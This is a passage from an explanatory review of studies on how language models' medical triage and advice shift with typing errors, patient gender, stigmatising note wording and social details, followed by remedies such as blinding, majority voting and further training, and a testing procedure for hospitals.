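| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Gourabathina and colleagues summarise the first column as a rise of about 7% to 9%. The column counts changes in both directions, so this does not mean that 7% to 9% more patients were told to stay at home. Across the nine rows, the advice changed 7.7 points more often than in the re-runs, and 3.8 of those points were changes towards self-management. If both columns are shares of all cases, as the definitions imply, about half of the extra changes were away from self-management.

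The shift away from seeing a clinician is more convincing. Changes in that direction rose by 3.3 points on average, while changes in both directions together rose by only 2.4, so changes towards a visit must have become slightly rarer. However, the researchers write that their results show brittleness and that nobody should expect a particular change to the text to push the advice reliably one way.

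Some of the altered messages are also imperfect imitations of real patients. The researchers use random typing errors, such as "somekthing", to represent people with little English or little experience of computers. But people with limited English make different mistakes, such as choosing a wrong word or leaving out a tense. An unsure patient has arguably given weaker evidence, because someone who only thinks he has a rash may not have one. Capitals and stray spaces are cleaner tests because they can't plausibly alter the medical facts.

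### Larger errors for women

The altered messages led to more mistakes for women than for men. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7 percentage points more errors for female patients. Under most of the nine changes, the models were more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician for women than for men, including when the women needed one. Self-management advice was often less stable for men, but the models still wrongly told more women to manage at home.

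This comparison is weaker evidence than a test that changes only a word, because the women and men were different people with different complaints. If more of the women had borderline problems, the answers about them would have changed more regardless of gender. The sample is also small, and the researchers had clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The gender-swapped messages can't resolve this either, because the published figure averages swaps from women to men with swaps from men to women.

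The researchers then removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between patients the model took for women and those it took for men. That fits the evidence from inside OLMo, where the name of a disease was enough to convey a gender.

In a further experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style cases, either from a written summary or through a simulated conversation. Seven of the nine changes lowered accuracy, by 5 to 9 points each. The average loss was 7.5 points for the written summary and between 6.9 and 7.6 for the three conversational versions, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. Oddly, very different changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Swapping the patient's gender, for example, reduced it about as much as scattering spaces through the text. Something common to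 all the altered runs may therefore have contributed to the loss.

### A retest against physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work with real doctors and five newer models, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. It covered only gender and tone. Nobody appears to have published the same test of typing errors, spaces and capitals on models released in 2026.

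Ten physicians answered the same yes-or-no questions about home care, visits and tests. Three of them judged each original case, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The tone changes were milder than in the first study, usually an added "really" or "maybe".

GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but scored 10 points lower when patients wrote more dramatically. Some of that drop may come from comparing different cases, because the researchers changed the tone only in patients' own messages, while the 91.7% also covers exam-style cases. A fairer comparison uses the same cases before and after the tone change, and includes only those in which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same.

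| | Average change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The models' losses are informative because different physicians read the two versions of each case and their majorities reached the same decision. The researchers kept only cases where these majorities agreed, so the physicians' score could hardly have fallen and its stability means very little.

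Most errors in this study were towards too much care. The models recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often increased the excess. The apparent reversal of the 2025 result is weak evidence that models became more cautious, because the two studies measured different things. The 2025 study's main error measure counted only errors that wrongly reduced care, and a small model extracted the advice from free text. The later study counted errors in both directions and required the models to answer yes or no, a difference in format that mattered a lot in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

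### Health literacy and language

Models released in 2026 respond to how knowledgeable a patient sounds. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, in English and Chinese. They wrote formal and colloquial versions of each, using either correct medical terms and a clear structure or vaguer lay wording. They also varied the framing, which brought the total to 4,320 prompts, and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and the older Llama 3.3 70B.

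The models answered practically every question without evasion, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. However, vaguer lay wording led to answers that left out more, raising the omission score by 0.12 on a scale from 1 (nothing important missing) to 5. This increase appeared in all five models. Answers to vaguer questions also gave slightly less concrete advice about what to do next.

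Colloquial questions got answers as complete as formal ones, so informality didn't cause this. A patient who knew the medical terms could apparently write casually and get just as complete an answer. Chinese questions got slightly fuller answers than English ones overall, except from Llama in the most direct comparison.

The literacy effect is consistent but small, at 0.12 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, so a patient's choice of chatbot matters more than her vocabulary. Another language model scored the answers, and its omission scores exactly matched those of human raters 82% of the time. Even a slight tendency to mark down plainly worded answers could account for part of the literacy effect. Some omissions may also be reasonable, though missing next steps are harder to defend. For example, one question concerns how mast cells release histamine in hives,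 and a person who asks in lay terms why she is itching may not want the cell biology.

Xu and colleagues checked their benchmark against 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that omitted more on the benchmark also tended to omit more when answering the real posts. This supports the benchmark's ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that real patients with low health literacy get less complete answers.

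### Stigmatising words in clinical notes

Language models used in hospitals read notes that doctors and nurses write about patients, and some of those notes express doubt, blame or contempt. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, cite experiments in which doctors who read such notes chose less aggressive treatment than doctors who read neutral ones. Young and Matthews cite a study at the Mount Sinai Health System that linked negative language in emergency psychiatric notes to disparities in later diagnoses of schizophrenia.

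Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether models react as the doctors did. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each case with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, seven of each. To express doubt, for example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" The vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

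Nine models released in 2025 or 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, chose among four treatments for each patient. For the man with sickle cell disease, the options ranged from an injection of ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a large dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle ones 50 each and the most intensive 100.

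All nine models shifted towards less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. One altered sentence caused a statistically significant shift, and the shift grew as the researchers altered more sentences. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment the most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, possibly because no blood test or scan can confirm it, so there is little evidence to counter doubt expressed in the notes. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted the most and GLM-5.0 the least.

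The models also filled in a questionnaire on clinicians' attitudes, with items such as how much they respected the patient and how likely he was to exaggerate. Scores fell in every model and every condition, though these results matter less than those on treatment. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as damage to the model's underlying picture of the patient. More modestly, a model asked to answer as a clinician may simply be predicting how the writer of such a note would have answered, which the note makes fairly obvious.

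There are three reasons for caution about the size of the effect:

- The altered phrases sometimes changed facts as well as tone. In one pair, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently" overuses it. In another, discomfort limits the patient's movement in the neutral version, while the stigmatising version puts the same result down to poor effort and so removes a symptom.
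- The scale rewards intensity, and nobody set a correct answer. The score for sickle cell disease is highest for the largest opioid dose, which isn't necessarily the safest choice. The study therefore measures a change in treatment and can't show how often the new choice was wrong.
- There were only four underlying cases. The researchers ran each one with 128 combinations of name, age, sex and other details, which gives precise results for those four patients and much weaker evidence about others.

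But random variation wouldn't move nine models in the same direction, and the pain score is the same in both versions of the "still a 10" pair.

### Stigmatising language compared with identity labels

Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' identities in the same cases, and found that stigmatising language affected treatment far more than the patient's name, age, sex, race or sexual orientation did. They conclude that the main source of unequal care from language models is shifting from open prejudice about identity to the wording of notes.

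The first half of this agrees with the pain audit, in which race and sex labels had very little effect on current models. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a race label is a word or two, while the stigmatising versions contained as many as 21 altered passages. Comparing one altered sentence with one label would be fairer.

The effect of stigmatising language on unequal care also depends on how much more often doctors use it about one group than another. Suppose a doubting phrase lowers the chance of adequate pain relief by 20 percentage points, and doctors are 5 points more likely to write such phrases about Black patients. The resulting racial gap is 1 point, no bigger than a label alone could cause. If doctors are 30 points more likely to write them about patients with sickle cell disease than about others in equal pain, the gap is 6 points. Huang and colleagues did not measure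 how often doctors write such phrases about either group, so their experiment shows that stigmatising notes can harm the patients they describe, but not how much they contribute to any group's disadvantage.

### Insurance, housing and medical history in triage

Triage notes often record facts about a patient's life that are neither symptoms nor stigmatising language. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such details with GPT-4o mini, using 220 emergency records from a Boston hospital. Each detail was written as a favourable and an unfavourable sentence, such as having comprehensive private insurance or having no insurance. For about three-quarters of the details, the model's average triage level differed significantly between the two versions.

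Some details moved the level in the same direction whichever sentence Zhang used. Zhang infers that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. Another possible explanation is that even a reassuring statement can suggest a problem, since a nurse seldom records that a patient feels safe at home unless something made her ask.

Several of the unfavourable sentences also contain clinical information. For example, the uninsured patient has been putting off care because of the cost, and the night-shift worker reports frequent fatigue. A triage nurse might reasonably take either into account.

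Zhang's ambulance analysis is one of the few to cover both factors in the formula. GPT-4o mini rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent. In the Boston records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had placed at the same urgency level. A hospital using the model would therefore tend to see white patients sooner, even if the prompt never mentioned race. However, Zhang inferred this gap rather than measuring it in the model's output. The sentence about the ambulance also described a delay in getting transport, which may have contributed to the higher urgency ratings.

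A larger audit, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, followed in October 2026. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues added one line of background at a time to 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They started with ten open models and dropped one that was unstable. In the prompt, they told the models to judge only by clinical condition and to disregard factors including insurance, housing, language, psychiatric history and substance use.

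Many models changed their answers anyway. GPT-OSS-120B kept its original triage level in only 43% of cases after a line about money or living conditions was added. MedGemma 27B moved 37% of cases to a less urgent level and 4% to a more urgent one. Larger models and medically trained models were not reliably more consistent.

The researchers compared each answer with the answer to the same case without the added line, so their figures are hard to interpret. Almost any addition changed some answers, and the researchers had no neutral control, such as a line about the patient's eye colour. Adding "stable permanent housing" led one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to lower the urgency in 18% of cases. Comparing opposite descriptions with each other is more informative. The next table does this for Qwen, showing the number of cases per 100 that became more urgent minus the number that became less urgent. The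 last column is for a copy of the model that the researchers trained further on triage cases.

| Comparison | Qwen 2.5 7B | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless or unstable housing, against stable housing | 30.7 more urgent | 3.7 more urgent |
| Psychiatric history, against none | 20.2 more urgent | 7.4 more urgent |
| Needs an interpreter, against speaks English | 17.6 more urgent | 0.9 more urgent |
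| Uninsured, against privately insured | 7.7 more urgent | 4.5 more urgent |
| Active substance use, against none | 4.8 less urgent | 5.1 more urgent |

Most of these differences favour the patient one would expect to be worse off. This is still harmful, because sending one child ahead makes another wait, in this case the child whose record mentions a stable home. Substance use is the exception in the original model, though the difference is small. It is also a strange detail to add, since many of the patients were presumably too young to have been treated for addiction.

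Human triage tends to show the opposite pattern. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) lists Medicaid insurance and a preference for Spanish among the known risk factors for lower priority in emergency departments. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of mental-health visits, staff under-triaged 10.4% of visits by patients who preferred Spanish and 8.3% by those who preferred English. Under-triage rates for Black and white patients were almost the same.

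Race can matter more in combination with another detail. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that Black patients with a substance use disorder had lower odds of being assigned an urgent triage level than white patients with one. The October audit couldn't detect this kind of combined effect in a model because it added only one detail at a time.

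### Judging the changes by patients' outcomes

All these audits count a change in triage level as a fault, but some changes may be improvements. If homeless patients are sicker than other patients with the same symptoms, a model that rates them as more urgent will be right more often. Researchers can test this by checking the patients' later outcomes.

Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that found harmful changes when the prompt mentioned psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but found none for race, language or insurance.

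This division fits much of the other evidence. Race labels have had little effect on urgency in recent audits, while clinicians themselves often hold the details on the harmful list against patients. Developers may also have given less thought to a history of frequent visits than to race. But Qwen's answers changed with both insurance and language, so the finding on these details doesn't mean that models ignore them. Common changes can still do no measurable harm, for instance if they mostly raise patients' urgency ratings.

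Outcomes aren't a perfect standard either. As with calibration, a model that underrates psychiatric patients' need for care will appear right if doctors send those patients home too readily.

### Which details may properly affect care

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change a triage level unless they affect how ill the patient is or how much of the history is available. In their view, an ambulance crew's advance warning, a recent hospital stay or danger at home may sometimes be a valid reason to change it.

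The exception about available history is important for language barriers because a nurse who can't question a patient properly knows less about him, so it is sensible to be more careful until an interpreter arrives. Qwen's higher urgency for such patients might be defensible for that reason, but giving them less pain relief or shorter advice would be much harder to defend.

For other details, the direction of the change is often a better guide than its existence:

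| Detail | A reasonable response | An unreasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Injects drugs | Suspect a serious infection sooner when there is fever or back pain | Discount the patient's report of pain |
| Psychiatric history | Ask about suicide; check for drug interactions | Attribute chest pain to anxiety without an electrocardiogram |
| Repeated visits for one complaint | Look for a diagnosis that earlier doctors missed | Assume that nothing is wrong this time either |
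| Unsafe at home | Ask about hidden injuries; plan a safe discharge | Treat the injuries as less urgent |

Facts about the hospital should not affect the urgency level, because a crowded department may have to make patients wait longer, but crowding doesn't make them less ill. In the October audit, even the further-trained Qwen lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when told that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday.

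Stigmatising notes are the most awkward case because the stigmatising language often also conveys clinical facts. One of the Johns Hopkins notes describes a man with cirrhosis as "noncompliant" with his diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid. In the neutral version, he couldn't take them consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The missed doses matter because they suggest that the fluid built up for lack of the drug, and that the drug may still work. A model that ignored them might recommend a stronger treatment he doesn't need. A model used to rewrite such notes, as the next section discusses, therefore has to remove the blame but keep facts such as missed doses.

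## Methods for reducing unwanted effects

A hospital that finds one of these effects in its model can change the prompt, combine several answers, or train the model further. The best comparison of prompts comes from *EQUITRIAGE*, in which Young and Matthews ran their sex-swapped triage cases through five models with four prompts:

- **Baseline:** the model acts as an experienced triage nurse and gives a level with a brief justification.
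- **Fairness instruction:** the baseline prompt, plus an order to judge only by clinical severity and not to let demographics influence the decision.
- **Blinded:** the baseline prompt, with the patient's name, age and sex removed and pronouns changed to "they".
- **Step by step:** the model works through the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before it chooses a level.

Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the model's agreement with the nurses' triage levels. The agreement score, weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

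| Model | Baseline | Fairness instruction | Blinded | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%; 0.60 | 11.7%; 0.60 | 0.5%; 0.58 | 11.6%; 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%; 0.46 | 38.1%; 0.42 | 4.8%; 0.42 | 46.9%; 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%; 0.54 | 11.3%; 0.51 | 11.9%; 0.45 | 57.5%; 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%; 0.50 | 34.3%; 0.43 | 13.5%; 0.46 | 46.9%; 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%; 0.44 | 48.9%; 0.37 | 63.5%; 0.21 | 63.9%; −0.02 |

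Flip rates reflect both bias and noise, so the next table gives the net disadvantage to women per 100 pairs, calculated from the study's flip rates and ratios. A negative number means men fared worse. The table omits the blinded prompt because it makes the text of both versions of a case identical.

| Model | Baseline | Fairness instruction | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
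| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

### Instructions to ignore identity

The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's bias against women by about two-thirds with no loss of agreement, but it had almost no effect on DeepSeek, the most biased model.

In GPT-4.1-Nano, the instruction produced a bias against men about as large as DeepSeek's bias against women. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions can backfire by drawing attention to demographics. The rise in the flip rate to 38.1% doesn't prove this, because nobody measured how often the model changed its answer when given the same instruction and case again. But random variation would have split the roughly 3,560 flips about evenly, and the man got the less urgent level in about 400 more of them than the woman. Mistral's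 flip rate also rose steeply, but its flips were split almost evenly, so the instruction may only have made that model less stable.

Results on diagnosis were just as mixed. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, added a similar instruction to difficult cases from a medical journal. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so the instruction made its answers less accurate without making them more equal. Llama 3's accuracy fell by 2.1 points for women and 0.5 for men, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changed by less than half a point for either. These models are old and some of the differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a wording that works across models and tasks.

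More detailed instructions aren't a reliable fix, since many models in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* responded to factors they were instructed to disregard.

### Blinding

Blinding removed the direct effect of the patient's stated sex in both Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 11.9%. Gemini's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because the compared texts are identical after blinding and the flip rate then measures only noise.

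To limit the loss of accuracy, Young and Matthews had decided that a remedy should not lower agreement by more than 0.05. Gemini, GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral stayed within that limit, but DeepSeek lost 0.09 and Nemotron 0.23. Some of the loss probably comes from removing age, which often matters in triage.

Young and Matthews therefore tried a version that removed the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek still rated women less urgent 1.25 times as often as men, compared with 1.00 times when age was removed too. The researchers conclude that part of the bias comes from age. This is doubtful, because the male and female versions of a case have the same age. Once name and sex are removed, the two texts are identical with or without the age, so they can't favour the man except by chance. They ran each age-preserving case only once and compared the answer with the answer to the original, unblinded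 note, so the remaining gap probably reflects bias in the original answers.

Blinding can still fail when other details reveal the patient's sex. A prescription for a prostate drug does so about as clearly as the word "man", and Ahsan and colleagues found that a disease name alone could convey gender inside a model. A swap test can't detect this, so the hospital would have to compare real women and men who received the same level and check whether one group turned out to be sicker.

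Blinding can also remove something a doctor needs. Suppose a triage note reads:

> Maya, 27-year-old woman. Pain low on the right side since this morning, nearly fainted in the shower. Pulse 98, blood pressure 108/70, temperature normal. No regular medicines.

A doctor would think of an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding while the vital signs still look acceptable, and would want a pregnancy test and probably an ultrasound straight away. Blinding removes "Maya, 27-year-old woman", so the patient could be a man of 60 with a kidney stone or a boy of 12 with appendicitis, and the model has much less reason to choose level 2. Restoring only the age helps just a little, because the patient could still be a man, who can't have an ectopic pregnancy.

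One solution is to replace the patient's identity label with the relevant clinical fact, such as "could be pregnant, not yet tested". This is also more accurate for a transgender man, whose note might otherwise say only "man". But somebody has to decide in advance which facts each kind of case needs, and the software will fail on cases nobody anticipated.

Another option is to keep the patient's identity in the prompt and run the case twice, once describing a woman and once describing a man. Young and Matthews describe a version that uses the most common of the two answers as the final level, but neither is more common when they differ, so the hospital needs another rule. Taking the more urgent level would protect Maya, since the version describing a woman should get level 2. It would also stop the patient's stated sex from affecting the result, apart from noise. However, this method doubles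 the number of runs, and the rule would send some patients ahead who could have waited. DeepSeek gave different levels in 12% of pairs, so the hospital would often need the rule.

### Rewriting the note

Removing identity details doesn't help when the problem is a doctor's hostile wording, so Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the notes in their study of stigmatising language. Each model received definitions of doubt, blame and contempt, reworded the note in neutral terms while keeping the objective information, and then chose a treatment based on its own version.

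Rewriting the note worked less well than giving the model more time to reason about the original. The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them. That may be true, but even a perfect rewrite could not have fully restored the neutral note. After removing a phrase such as "poor effort", a model that isn't allowed to add information can't restore the mention of discomfort that the phrase replaced.

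Huang and colleagues had the same model do both the rewriting and the treating, which they consider more realistic than adding a second model. A small, specialised detector might still be practical. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians labelled 1,015 excerpts from childbirth notes at a New York hospital system as stigmatising, favourable or neutral. The researchers trained several models on 60% of the excerpts and tested them on some of the others.

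The measure was F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. GatorTron, a clinical model with 345 million parameters, scored 0.96 after training. Llama 3.3, which is about 200 times larger, scored 0.34 with a plain instruction, 0.78 when the prompt pointed out the suspicious word, and 0.84 with an optimised prompt and examples.

However, the trained GatorTron scored only 0.66 on notes from a Boston hospital. Words change meaning between departments. For example, "difficult" described the delivery of a baby in the childbirth notes, but a patient who gave a poor account of his history in the Boston notes. Every excerpt contained a word from the researchers' list of loaded terms, but more than half of the excerpts at each hospital were neutral. A hospital that deleted these words would therefore mostly be editing harmless sentences.

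Landi and colleagues also found all their excerpts by searching for the listed words, so the score doesn't show how well the detector would find contempt expressed in other ways. A detector only flags passages, and a clinician who knows the patient is better placed than any model to judge whether "poor effort" meant the patient was in pain.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, was the worst of the four tested in *EQUITRIAGE*. It reduced agreement with the nurses in all five models and raised flip rates in four. In DeepSeek, the number of flips rose almost fivefold and bias against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs, even though the ratio of women to men rated less urgent fell from 2.15 to 1.35.

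Gemini's flip rate didn't rise, but only because it put 93% of all patients in level 1, the level for cardiac arrest. Young and Matthews think that a model that lists risk factors one by one treats each as a reason for more urgency. This is plausible for moderate changes, but less so for a capable model handling a prescription refill. A scoring fault could produce the same result, for example if the software read the "1" at the start of a numbered list as the triage level. Reading a few dozen of the written answers would show which explanation is correct.

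In Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, stigmatising notes changed treatment less when the models' reasoning setting was raised to high or maximum. The effect still grew with the number of hostile passages in the notes. For the patient with cirrhosis, the benefit of extra reasoning almost vanished when the notes contained the most hostile passages. Extra reasoning also barely improved the models' scores on the questionnaire about attitudes to patients.

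The two results don't necessarily conflict. Huang and colleagues mainly increased the reasoning that developers had built into the models, while Young and Matthews imposed a fixed series of steps on models that answered directly by default. The tasks also differed, since one study measured a change in treatment and the other agreement on a five-level scale. However, Huang and colleagues tested the remedy on only one model per disease, always the one most affected by the hostile wording, so their result doesn't show how much a typical model would gain.

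### Majority voting

A hospital can run the same prompt several times and use the most common answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 by comparing separate groups of runs of the same case. The model's noise floor fell from 8.7% for single runs to 6.3% for a vote of three and 5.3% for a vote of five. The vote of five therefore removed 39% of the noise (95% interval 18% to 64%). For four small open models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

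Voting is expensive because every decision takes five runs, and it helps least where the model is most uncertain. If the chance of a "yes" is 10%, a majority of five will say "yes" less than 1% of the time. If the chance is exactly 50%, the majority is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and adding more runs doesn't change that. Most of Claude Haiku's decisions never varied, and about half of those that did were close to an even split.

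Taking the majority answer from five runs can't remove bias, because every run includes the detail that causes it. If a model under-triages a woman in 80% of runs, the majority answer will under-triage her 94% of the time. The hospital will see more consistent answers, but her chance of getting the right one falls from 20% to 6%.

Voting can also widen the gap between two patients. Suppose a model recommends emergency care for a man in 60% of runs and for an otherwise identical woman in 40%:

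| | Single run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care for the man | 60% | 68.3% |
| Emergency care for the woman | 40% | 31.7% |
| Gap, percentage points | 20 | 36.5 |
| Noise floor for either patient | 48% | 43.3% |

Voting slightly reduces the noise here but nearly doubles the gap between the man and the woman. With more runs per vote, the model would approach the extreme case, in which it always recommends emergency care for the man and never for the woman. In clear cases, voting narrows the gap instead. If single runs recommend emergency care for 97% of men and 90% of women, a vote of five recommends it for more than 99% of both, and the gap falls from 7 points to less than 1.

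A hospital that runs the model five times on each case and takes the majority answer could also show the clinician how the votes split. A three-to-two split means that an irrelevant detail could easily have decided the answer.

### Further training

Training changes the model itself, so it can reach problems that prompts don't. It also needs data, expertise and permission to modify the model. (Editing a model's activations, described earlier, needs the same access and has so far worked poorly on realistic notes.)

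The most encouraging result for triage came from training that did not target fairness. The October audit of children's triage trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 245 handbook-style cases and about 117,000 computer-written cases, using the levels that nurses had assigned. It used QLoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, so it needs far less computing power. After training, adding one line of background changed 5.3% of the model's answers, down from 16.0%.

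The model had probably learned which details determine a triage level, so other details affected its answers less. But it learned this from nurses' decisions, which are sometimes biased. If the nurses gave some children too low a priority compared with others who had the same symptoms, the model may consistently do the same, and adding a line of background to the prompt would not reveal it.

Training a model on cases in which the patient's gender or ethnicity has been swapped addresses bias more directly, but it can shift the bias to other groups. Benkirane and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples balanced by gender and ethnicity. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0, but the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 6.0 points to 7.9. Of the five ethnic groups, Black patients were diagnosed most accurately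 before training and least accurately afterwards. Differences of a few points may be partly due to chance, but they are a good reason to test every group after correcting a bias against one.

Preference training teaches a model to favour one kind of answer over another. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used it to make answers about labelled patients resemble answers about unlabelled ones:

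1. A teacher model, Gemini, answered a medical question that didn't mention the patient's identity.
2. The teacher added a randomly chosen race and gender to the question.
3. The model in training answered the new question twice.
4. Software picked whichever answer was closer in meaning to the teacher's.
5. Training made that answer more probable than the other by a set margin.

The researchers trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters this way, with about 1,500 questions. Before training, one model showed differences of more than 15 percentage points between groups on 6 of 10 questions about ordering scans. After training, the gaps in pain treatment, scans and referrals shrank in all four models, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 research questions. The method worked almost as well when a model acted as its own teacher, which suggests it doesn't depend on having a much better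 model to copy.

This trains a model to answer as if it had been blinded, so it has the same weakness. Poulain and colleagues warn that the training questions must leave out cases such as pregnancy, where sex should change the answer. The guessing experiment by Tsintsiper and colleagues suggests that some models might assume a heart patient is a man when the patient's sex isn't stated. If the teacher model does this, training will give women the answer meant for men, and swap tests will miss the error because both sexes will get the same answer.

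Most of these methods are meant to make a model give the same answer when a patient's demographic details are swapped. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is instead meant to make a model equally accurate for different groups of real patients, which is what model C in the first section needed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, common kinds of patient dominate training because they supply most of the examples. EQPO gives more weight to groups that are small or that the model handles badly. If one group has 100 times as many examples as another, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

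In one model with 8 billion parameters, weighting groups during reinforcement learning reduced the largest difference in F1 between groups by 42.7% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests used X-rays, skin photographs and other images, so nobody knows yet whether the method would help with triage notes. It can't help with a case that the model gets wrong on every attempt, whatever weight the group has, because the model learns by comparing better and worse answers to the same case.

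*BiasGRPO* (2026) used a related method to reduce social bias in general text, and the method outperformed two older kinds of preference training. The experiment used Phi-2, a small general-purpose model that its developers had not trained to avoid bias, so the result is weak evidence about the models that hospitals use now.

### Checks before use and after each update

The same remedy can help one model and harm another, so a hospital has to test the system it will use, with the exact model version, full prompt, temperature, answer format and any software that searches records or filters answers.

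A workable procedure would be:

1. **Collect cases.** Take several hundred from the hospital's own records, with plenty of borderline ones and enough of each common complaint to analyse separately. Have clinicians set the acceptable answers and mark the cases where age or sex should matter. Keep some of those, such as Maya's, to check that the model still responds to them.
2. **Set limits.** Decide how much extra under-triage in any group would be too much before seeing any results.
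3. **Measure the noise.** Run a sample of the cases about ten times each, in random order, and calculate the noise floor separately for each decision.
4. **Swap details.** Change sex, race, insurance and housing one at a time, comparing opposite descriptions rather than a description with nothing. Then change things unrelated to identity, such as abbreviations, a relative's opinion or a doubting phrase. Test the direction of the differences as well as their number.
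5. **Check accuracy by group.** Compare the model's answers with the clinicians' and, where possible, with what later happened to the patients. This can find blind spots that swapping misses.
6. **Read the explanations.** Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model can keep the same answer for two patients while adding assumptions about one of them, for example that she won't take her medicine. The next doctor may act on that remark.
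7. **Repeat everything with the remedy in place.** Use new cases for the final test. If a hospital tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap, part of that prompt's success will be luck.

Detecting a bias as large as DeepSeek's takes about 500 pairs, or 1,000 requests, and measuring the noise by running 50 cases ten times takes another 500. This is cheap for a single question, but the cost grows with every detail tested and every step the model performs. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the hospitals serving the most patients on Medicaid or with limited English are often the least able to pay for such tests.

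The hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change. A company may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so some tests need to be repeated on a regular schedule. Some companies return a code with each answer that identifies the system version, but this may not help much. Bellibatlu and colleagues received 48 different codes from 400 requests to one hosted model.

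A practical compromise is to run a fixed set of cases every week or month and repeat the full test if the answers change more than they usually vary. Young and Matthews also recommend recording each of the model's suggestions beside the nurse's final triage level, and returning to ordinary triage if the two often disagree. The remedy also needs retesting after a model update, because a fairness instruction that helped the old version could have the same effect on the new one as it had on GPT-4.1-Nano.

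## How model output affects clinicians, patients and legal duties

Most experiments so far examine only the model's answer. A wrong answer harms a patient only if someone believes it and acts on it, and even then another person may notice the mistake in time.

Suppose a hospital's triage model wrongly assigns low urgency to 40 more women than men, out of 1,000 of each. If nurses accept the model's rating half the time, 20 more women than men wait too long. If a second nurse checks on the waiting room and catches three-quarters of these mistakes, the difference falls to five. If a chatbot with the same error rates advises people at home, and they also accept its advice half the time, the difference stays at 20 because nobody checks on them.

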